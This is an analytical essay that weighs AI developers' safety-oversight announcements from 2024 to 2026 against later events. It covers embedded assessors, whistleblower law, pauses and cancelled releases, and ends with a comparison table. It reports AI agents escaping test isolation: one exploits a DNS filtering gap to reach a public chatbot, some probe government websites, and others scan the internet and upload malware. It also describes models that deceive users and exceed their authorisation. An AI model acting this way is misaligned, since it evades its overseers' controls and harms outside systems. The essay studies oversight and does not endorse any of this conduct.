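In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold, which METR thought the models might already have crossed. Earlier that year, METR (2026) had published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February report, and said it expected the public report to change in line with the updated review. Getting a company to correct a document is a modest constraint, but a stronger one than providing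 a favourable quotation for a press release.

Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Even narrow categories of redaction can evidently cover a lot when the subject is how a company builds its models. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions.

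That freedom makes METR's other reports more useful. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers can give that assurance more weight because METR has shown elsewhere that it will say when redactions do remove something important.

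### From "employee-like access" to the published terms

The phrase "employee-like access" comes from a September 2026 pledge by Dario Amodei, quoted at length in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. On September 12, Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI.

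Ten days later, OpenAI published the four areas and seven principles it wanted assessors to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) notes that these included time to fix findings before publication. By mid-November the company had signed its four agreements, and Transluce said its own access was "not comparable" to that of an employee. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request for more access.

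Researchers told NPR that the scheme fell far short of Altman's promise. Von Arx complained that the assessments were very narrow in scope and that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

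The first part of this reply is only partly convincing. There may be no agreed standard for embedded assessment, but Altman set one himself when he promised access to whatever an employee can see. An ordinary employee can read Slack and talk to a colleague without approval. Anthropic had also begun a broader scheme a month earlier, so broader terms were evidently possible. OpenAI may have had sound security reasons for going more slowly, but then it could have explained why the promise had changed. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the scheme as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Companies have similarly dropped emissions targets from their reports without drawing attention to the change.

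The second part is a forecast that outsiders will be able to check. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the terms.

A dispute over the scope of one outside assessment was an early discouraging sign. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described six people working inside OpenAI for four months on four questions: whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the reply of OpenAI's Mark Chen,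 who called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that the company had intended to give and objected to Apollo's going public during negotiations.

OpenAI had offered "selected" models and training records for a first stage, so Chen's reading is possible. But if Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo can't answer its third question at all, because one part of a training run does not show what models did when staff used them. Nightingale also judged the access insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

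Outsiders learned of this dispute less than three weeks after the announcement because Apollo had kept the right to discuss its working conditions. If Apollo had accepted the confidentiality terms in OpenAI's earlier contract excerpts, outsiders might have seen only its name on a list.

### Employees as a source

Employees can learn what a company does without being invited to assess it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases exposed by someone other than the company's own leadership, employees revealed about 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties.

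Fraud is easier to recognise than weak safety oversight, so these shares may not apply to AI. But they show why an assessor who can talk only to approved employees loses much of the benefit of inside access.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026 and accused them of a breach of trust. According to 机器之心's Chinese report *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026), OpenAI said it dismissed them because an internal investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, including suspected sharing of confidential material with outside safety evaluators beyond established procedures. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

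Korbak and colleagues dispute this in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and they write that internal policies were then "being developed in real time" and that he tried to follow them. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. They write that he checked with his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents and understood that senior people supported the work. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she had asked for the access to be removed, that the IT department failed to do so, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. The three also deny leaking a story to The Information.

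The rules in force at the time, the messages to METR and the managers' replies would do much to show who is right. The public has none of these, but the Safety and Security Committee could ask for them.

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues still at OpenAI afraid to speak, and asked the company to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, employees who don't know what is allowed will avoid even work that is. Silence from OpenAI's staff is therefore weaker evidence that all is well than it was in September.

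The letter also urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November. The narrow terms of the wider scheme are consistent with what the researchers feared, but OpenAI might have chosen them even without the dismissals.

#### What whistleblower law adds

California's SB 53 protects employees who report dangers if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting, or bind them by contract to keep quiet, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have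 acted the same way without the report.

The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who makes a report, and share the reports with directors at least quarterly. Directors would then find it harder to claim they had not been told about a reported problem.

These rules make it riskier for a company to announce a review that never took place, because a safety employee who knows the truth can go to the attorney general. But they protect only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem. They don't cover reports to journalists or to outside assessors such as METR, so an employee who tells an embedded assessor that management has misled the assessor may have to rely on the company's goodwill.

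SB 53 doesn't offer whistleblowers a share of any fine. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they could often claim a share of the money the government recovered, and only 14% elsewhere. AI researchers are well paid and may hold valuable shares, so they have an unusually large amount of money to lose by speaking up.

### Mandatory audits and the risk of a badge

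Embedded assessors work inside Anthropic and OpenAI only with the companies' permission. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it depends on that permission, has too few staff and has too many social ties to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its November reports are some evidence that it isn't too close to criticise, but Gyges's point about permission still holds. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't remove its examiners.

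Illinois will remove part of this discretion. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A developer will no longer be able to avoid outside review after an unwelcome report, and regular audits will make it easier to notice when its practices get worse.

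But the Gujarat audits were also mandatory, and most of the factories that broke the limit passed. AI audits could have much the same result if developers choose and pay their own auditors and nobody repeats the auditors' work. An audit that tests only whether a developer followed its own safety framework will also be easy to pass if the framework is vague. Once every large developer has an auditor, as with risk committees at large banks, outsiders will learn almost nothing from the fact that a developer has one, and will have to look at what the auditor found.

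Admitting an outside assessor can be evidence of real oversight, depending on the terms. In an invented example, every developer with real oversight would accept an assessor, and 80% of developers without it would too if they could limit the questions and the report. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.25 and raises a reader's estimate that the developer has real oversight from 50% to 56%. If the assessor can publish without a veto and describe whatever the company withheld, perhaps only 25% of developers without real oversight would accept. The ratio is then 4, and the estimate rises to 80%.

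On loose terms like the first, an assessor can lend a company credibility without constraining it. The company gains that credibility on the day of the announcement, months before there are any findings, and it can be very valuable. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight on the grounds that the government lacks the expertise, and has argued that hosting organisations like Apollo can keep the industry safe. Apollo's presence strengthens that argument whether or not Apollo can answer its four questions.

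An assessor's main protection against this is being willing to complain in public and, if necessary, to leave. Complaining puts future work at risk, because invitations come from the same few companies. Apollo complained anyway, which makes its eventual reports more believable. Readers should check first whether those reports cover all four questions or only the ones OpenAI gave Apollo enough access to answer.

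## AI oversight announcements compared with what followed

Readers can now check a few of AI developers' announcements about their safety reviews against later events. The research on boards, greenwashing and signalling suggests six questions to ask about each.

1. Is it specific? It should contain names, dates or numbers that could turn out to be wrong.
2. Did it cost something? A cost counts only if a company without real oversight would have been less willing to pay it.
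3. Does it include bad news? Bad news counts most when outsiders would not have found it themselves and when it doesn't advertise the product.
4. Is a false version punishable? Somebody must be able to make the company regret a lie.
5. Can an outsider check it? This could be a customer, an assessor, a journalist or a court.
6. Does it name a decision that changed, and who changed it?

The last part of the sixth question distinguishes restraint by management from intervention by an oversight body, which look alike from outside. Management shows restraint when it stops or delays its own project. An oversight body intervenes when it makes management change a plan that management would otherwise have carried out. Restraint can protect the public just as well at the time, but it lasts only as long as managers want it to, and they may want it less once a competitor releases a better model.

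These cases were selected rather than sampled, so they can't be used to calculate how often safety announcements are true. Most concern OpenAI, which had a series of very public problems in 2026 and published a lot about them.

### The Deployment Safety Board

The oldest case is useful because the company corrected its own account. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before release. In June 2024, Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's claim that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without waiting for the board's approval.

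A Microsoft spokesman denied this, saying that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the board had approved Microsoft's first release based on GPT-4. Microsoft later reversed itself, acknowledging that some of the Bing results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, although it approved them afterwards.

*The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's (2025) biography of Sam Altman, describes a similar problem inside OpenAI. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one.

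Microsoft's denial was proved false because it was specific enough to check. The spokesman may have repeated in good faith what colleagues had told him, but the denial still misled readers. In both episodes the correction began with an insider, a former employee in one and a director with the right to ask for documents in the other.

It is still unclear whether the board would have refused the Indian tests if Microsoft had asked in time. The later approval suggests it would not have, but by then the board had little reason to refuse, because the tests had already happened.

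### The o1 review and the chair's later answers

OpenAI's September 2024 announcement about o1 does badly on most of the six questions. It named the committee and said what the committee had reviewed, but it didn't give the review's outcome, and the sentence took little effort to write. It also said that company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, which shows how much the committee depended on the people it oversaw. The committee would also hear from the safety and security teams, which helps if they can speak freely.

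Descriptions of the committee's power have varied since then. In 2024 it could delay a release "along with the full board". In February 2025, OpenAI said the committee had that authority but didn't mention the full board. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted the chair, Zico Kolter, as saying it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A committee that can delay a release can overrule the chief executive, whereas one that can only request a delay needs someone else to agree. The variation may be only loose wording, but whether the committee can delay a release itself is the most important fact about it.

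In the same interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He later testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally requested two delays. The dates aren't public, so one or both requests may have come after the interview. Either way, the testimony weakens the case for keeping the number of requests secret.

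Kolter's testimony is much better evidence than the announcement, mainly because lying under oath is a crime and opposing lawyers can ask a witness difficult questions. OpenAI's openness has little to do with it. This is also the only case here with direct evidence that an oversight body intervened, though Kolter said that nobody pushed back.

In 2024, OpenAI also promised an integrated safety framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches", which the committee would approve. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise its Preparedness Framework and described new security and monitoring rules at length, but did not mention the committee. The committee may well have approved those rules, or may approve the revised framework later, but readers who remembered the 2024 promise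 would have expected the announcement to mention its role.

### The safeguards for GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level of cybersecurity ability in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the rating. If suitably equipped, a model at this level can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. Astra was the first model rated Critical, which required stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI released it two days after the paper was published.

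The announcements were fairly specific about those safeguards. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, monitoring and encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first, that paying customers would follow within days, and that only a small group of trusted testers would get the model's most powerful hacking abilities.

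Some of this was expensive for OpenAI. It acknowledged that the limits would prevent legitimate security work by businesses and government agencies, so it gave up some useful sales. It also estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for this. The spending is partly self-interested, since another attack like the one on Hugging Face would also be expensive, but that doesn't make it a bad signal, because a company that ignored its monitors would use the same computing power and get much less benefit from it.

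One claim OpenAI made in the run-up to the release is harder to credit. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI's belief, "based on retrospective testing", that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders can't easily repeat that test. The attack came from models that OpenAI was testing, not from its public products, so if the claim is true, OpenAI had effective protection and did not use it where it was needed. The company had already admitted in August that its monitoring did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools.

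The best independent evidence is a study of the released model that the UK government's AI Security Institute published on September 28. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026), an AFP report, says that GPT-6 Astra misbehaved more often in the institute's tests than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. In simulations, it carried out unprompted cyberattacks at significantly higher rates.

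Astra's safeguards are meant to contain a model that misbehaves, so this does not show that they failed, but it does mean that more depends on them. The system card's contents list includes sections on alignment tests by the institute and by Apollo Research, so OpenAI had at least some outside findings when it launched the model. It is not known whether the Safety and Security Committee saw those findings or, if it did, what it made of them.

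### The pause announced in August

OpenAI paused some of its research twice in 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped using its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its attempts. When OpenAI described these pauses on August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and a significant number of other jobs were waiting for better security.

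In the announcement, OpenAI admitted gaps in monitoring and wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It gave no figure, and an outsider would have needed the company's computing records to confirm that anything had stopped.

OpenAI did not attribute the pause to any board or committee, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, briefed reporters. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the changes as part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the attack. On this evidence, management exercised the restraint.

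One of the new rules does constrain the company through its employees. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A committee that meets every few weeks could not respond that quickly. The teams are not independent of management, but the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

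### The pause of September 20 to October 1

In its August announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had designed its new network controls so that a single compromise "does not, by itself, allow for unauthorized access to the internet". In the next incident, on September 20, an AI agent working on a search task with an offline copy of the web found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses. The agent used it to reach a public chatbot.

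IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case, the argument for why the work was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI's claim about network controls was therefore in doubt within five weeks, though the company had said in August that it had only started to introduce the controls.

The monitoring did better. OpenAI had aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. According to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the system raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the incident, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. Both results come from OpenAI's own account, not independent evidence. Still, readers can compare them with the August announcement only because it was specific.

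OpenAI stopped the affected run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system to look for other gaps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. The September 20 date may make OpenAI look slightly quicker to act than it was, because the wider pause began after the affected run ended and OpenAI announced the pause only on September 25.

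The pause did not affect ChatGPT or the service OpenAI sells to developers, so OpenAI lost research time but no immediate revenue. OpenAI also decided never to restart the affected training run. That may have been a large sacrifice, depending on how far the run had progressed, which OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed.

#### Pausing under pressure

Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the announcement came hours after the disclosure that OpenAI was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down, although President Trump had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

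Pressure of this kind makes a pause less informative about the company. In an invented example, 30% of companies with real oversight and 3% of companies without it would pause after such an incident in a quiet month. The likelihood ratio is 10, so a pause raises a reader's estimate of real oversight from 50% to 91%. With reporters and legislators watching, perhaps 90% of the first group and 45% of the second would pause. The ratio is then 2, and a pause raises the estimate from 50% to only 67%, even though companies with real oversight are more likely to pause.

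Paul Christiano announced on September 9 that he was joining the Safety and Security Committee, and in the same statement he listed slowing development "as necessary" among the things that developers could do. Eleven days later OpenAI stopped a run. OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided, and the timing alone is no evidence that the committee had any part in the decision.

OpenAI set a condition for resuming work, which is better than an open-ended promise to be careful, but outsiders had to take its word that it had met the condition. Three days after announcing the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed that structured safety documents should be compulsory before any major reinforcement learning run continues. The paper described full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal the company was still working towards, so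 the "safety case" that failed on September 20 was evidently more modest than its name suggests.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, September 28, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was better than its predecessors in some ways but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it described its work to users. Jackson (2026) adds in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and that it was more prone to deception than earlier ones.

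This is the best of OpenAI's announcements on the sixth question, because a named product did not go on sale, and for an unflattering reason. But the announcement came from an executive, and Jackson describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral". Nothing published so far shows that the committee refused the model or that management had wanted to release it. Jackson gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit but argues that a private company should not make such decisions alone. That is a sensible response to restraint by management, because the same managers can also approve a release without anyone else's agreement.

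OpenAI gave up less than "cancelled" implies. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for an improved model, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have appeared. A model that exceeded its instructions on customers' computers could easily have cost OpenAI more than this delay. A company that cared only about money might therefore have made the same choice, which lowers the likelihood ratio, though the decision was no less sensible.

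In the quoted remarks, Jain gives no number for the bar. This matters because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, and the UK institute found that it too behaved worse than its predecessors. It would help to see how GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 scored on the same tests, and the minimum score OpenAI required. If GPT-6.1 failed a standard that OpenAI had set beforehand and GPT-6.2 then passed it, the standard probably constrained the company. If OpenAI chose the standard after seeing the results, the cancellation reflects a judgement that may have been good but is harder to rely on next time.

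### Whether the Preparedness team still exists

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web that the company had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of this work.

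The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and The Next Web notes that this is not in dispute. The remaining disagreement is largely over whether several leaders in different areas with a common manager still make up a team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, and The Next Web admits it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own.

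OpenAI's denial was specific about who reports to whom, but it is hard to prove false, because a company can keep using a team's name for almost any arrangement. It would be more useful to know whether anyone still has the job of combining the separate assessments into one judgement about a model, how many people work on the assessments full time compared with June, and whether they can delay a launch if they haven't finished. An employee could answer these questions in a few minutes, and none of the answers would help an attacker.

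The reporting line is ambiguous evidence. The people who assess catastrophic risk report to Jain, who also explained why GPT-6.1 failed and so has publicly defended a cancelled release. But if one executive is responsible for both the assessments and the standard that models must meet, the Safety and Security Committee may hear about disagreements only if that executive passes them on.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

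In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The company said Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

Anyone could check the restriction by trying to buy access, but the reason for it was harder to check. As with other danger warnings, the announcement also advertised the model's power. The June safeguards are some evidence that the worry was sincere, since sending a paying customer's question to a weaker model makes the product noticeably worse for that customer. They would be better evidence if Anthropic had published in April its conditions for a wider release.

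It is less clear who decided to restrict Mythos. The accounts credit Anthropic as a company, which leaves open what the directors or the Long-Term Benefit Trust did. Under the versions of Anthropic's safety framework that applied from October 2024 until February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release a model. They had to tell the board and the Trust their decision before going ahead, but did not need their approval. This is only a hint about the Mythos decision, because version 3.0 had replaced that text by then. Without evidence that the directors or the Trust overruled anyone, the restriction counts as restraint by management.

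Anthropic's later statements were also soon tested. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that after OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behavior that might require a pause. But Beijing Business Today reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs that summer and disclosed three cases in which its models had escaped. An outside partner had set up the network isolation incorrectly. Models including Mythos 5 then scanned internet addresses and reached real servers, and one uploaded malware to a public library of Python code.

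Even if the fault lay in the partner's network and the models thought they were still inside the exercise, as Anthropic could reply, guardrails that depend on that network working are a weak argument against a pause. Anthropic had said in August that a pause was unnecessary, but it apparently came to see some need for one. By late September it had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, frozen the settings of some of its training environments and paused non-essential training.

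Anthropic's disclosure deserves more credit than its August statement. Two companies whose systems the models had entered did not know about it until Anthropic told them, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. The incidents also show that restricting a model's release does not contain it during tests, which is when both developers' models got out.

### Google DeepMind's model reports

Google DeepMind's reports describe a review process but give outsiders little basis for judging it. According to its 2025 technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, a group separate from the models' developers ran "assurance evaluations" to inform release decisions. The group shared its general findings with the developers but kept the test questions secret so that the developers could not train the models to pass. This design is sensible, and the description is more specific than a promise of careful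 review. But outsiders cannot tell from it whether the evaluations ever delayed a Gemini release.

The one piece of bad news in the reports was that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early warning level for cyberattack ability. Google DeepMind wrote that in response it would test more often and speed up work on safeguards, neither of which changes a release.

Timing was the weakest point. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available as an experimental model on March 25, 2025, but published its first model card, a short safety document, about three weeks later, so outsiders could not have used the card to object before people began using the model. This shows what to look for in Google DeepMind's reports on its newer models: the date the reviewers finished and anything they sent back. It does not settle how the company reviews those models.

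### The cases side by side

The table summarises the answers. "Lightly" under "Punishable if false?" mostly reflects California's SB 53, with its maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

| Announcement | Specific? | Costly? | Bad news? | Punishable if false? | Checkable? | Decision changed, and by whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's denial about the Indian tests, 2024 | Yes | No | No | Hardly | Yes, through insiders | None |
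| OpenAI's o1 review, 2024 | Partly | No | No | Hardly | No | None reported |
| Kolter's testimony | Partly: a number but no dates | Little | No | Yes, as perjury | Partly, in court | Two formal requests for delay, by the committee |
| Astra's safeguards, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Some | Lightly | Partly | Limits on access, by management |
| OpenAI's August pause | Mostly | Yes, amount unknown | Yes | Lightly | Hardly | Training delayed, by management |
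| OpenAI's September pause | Yes | Yes, amount unknown | Yes | Lightly | Hardly | One run abandoned and others paused, by management |
| GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled | Partly: no figure for the bar | Some weeks of delay | Yes | Lightly | The outcome, but not the reason | Release cancelled, by management |
| Preparedness team "not disbanded" | Partly | No | No | Hardly | Only by insiders | None |
| Mythos restricted, 2026 | Yes | Yes, partly offset | Yes, but flattering | Lightly | The restriction, but not the reason | Release limited, apparently by management |
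| Gemini 2.5 reports, 2025 | Partly | Little | Some | Hardly | Hardly | More testing, by management |

Adding up the "yes" answers would give a misleading score. Microsoft's denial was specific but turned out to be wrong, and Kolter's testimony is the most informative item here even though it was vague about dates. The questions also overlap, because a specific statement is easier to check, and one that outsiders can check is easier to punish if it is false.

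OpenAI's announcements from 2026 do much better than its o1 announcement on cost and bad news. This doesn't prove that the company has become more open, because it had more bad news to report and much of it was going to come out anyway. But it also published details that later embarrassed it, such as the August claim about network controls. A company interested only in its reputation would have kept those details vague.

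The last column is less encouraging, because management appears to have made the change in almost every row where something changed. The oversight bodies may have done nothing, they may have acted in private, or managers may have complied before the bodies had to step in, for example by blocking a release. Readers can't tell which from a list of public announcements.

Internal records could help show whether a review committee influences launches. If launch plans regularly change in the weeks before the committee's review, with extra tests or later dates, managers probably expect it to refuse weak proposals. If the launch date is fixed before the review and never moves, the committee is probably idle. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably have the drafts and calendars needed for this comparison, and their embedded assessors could ask to see them.
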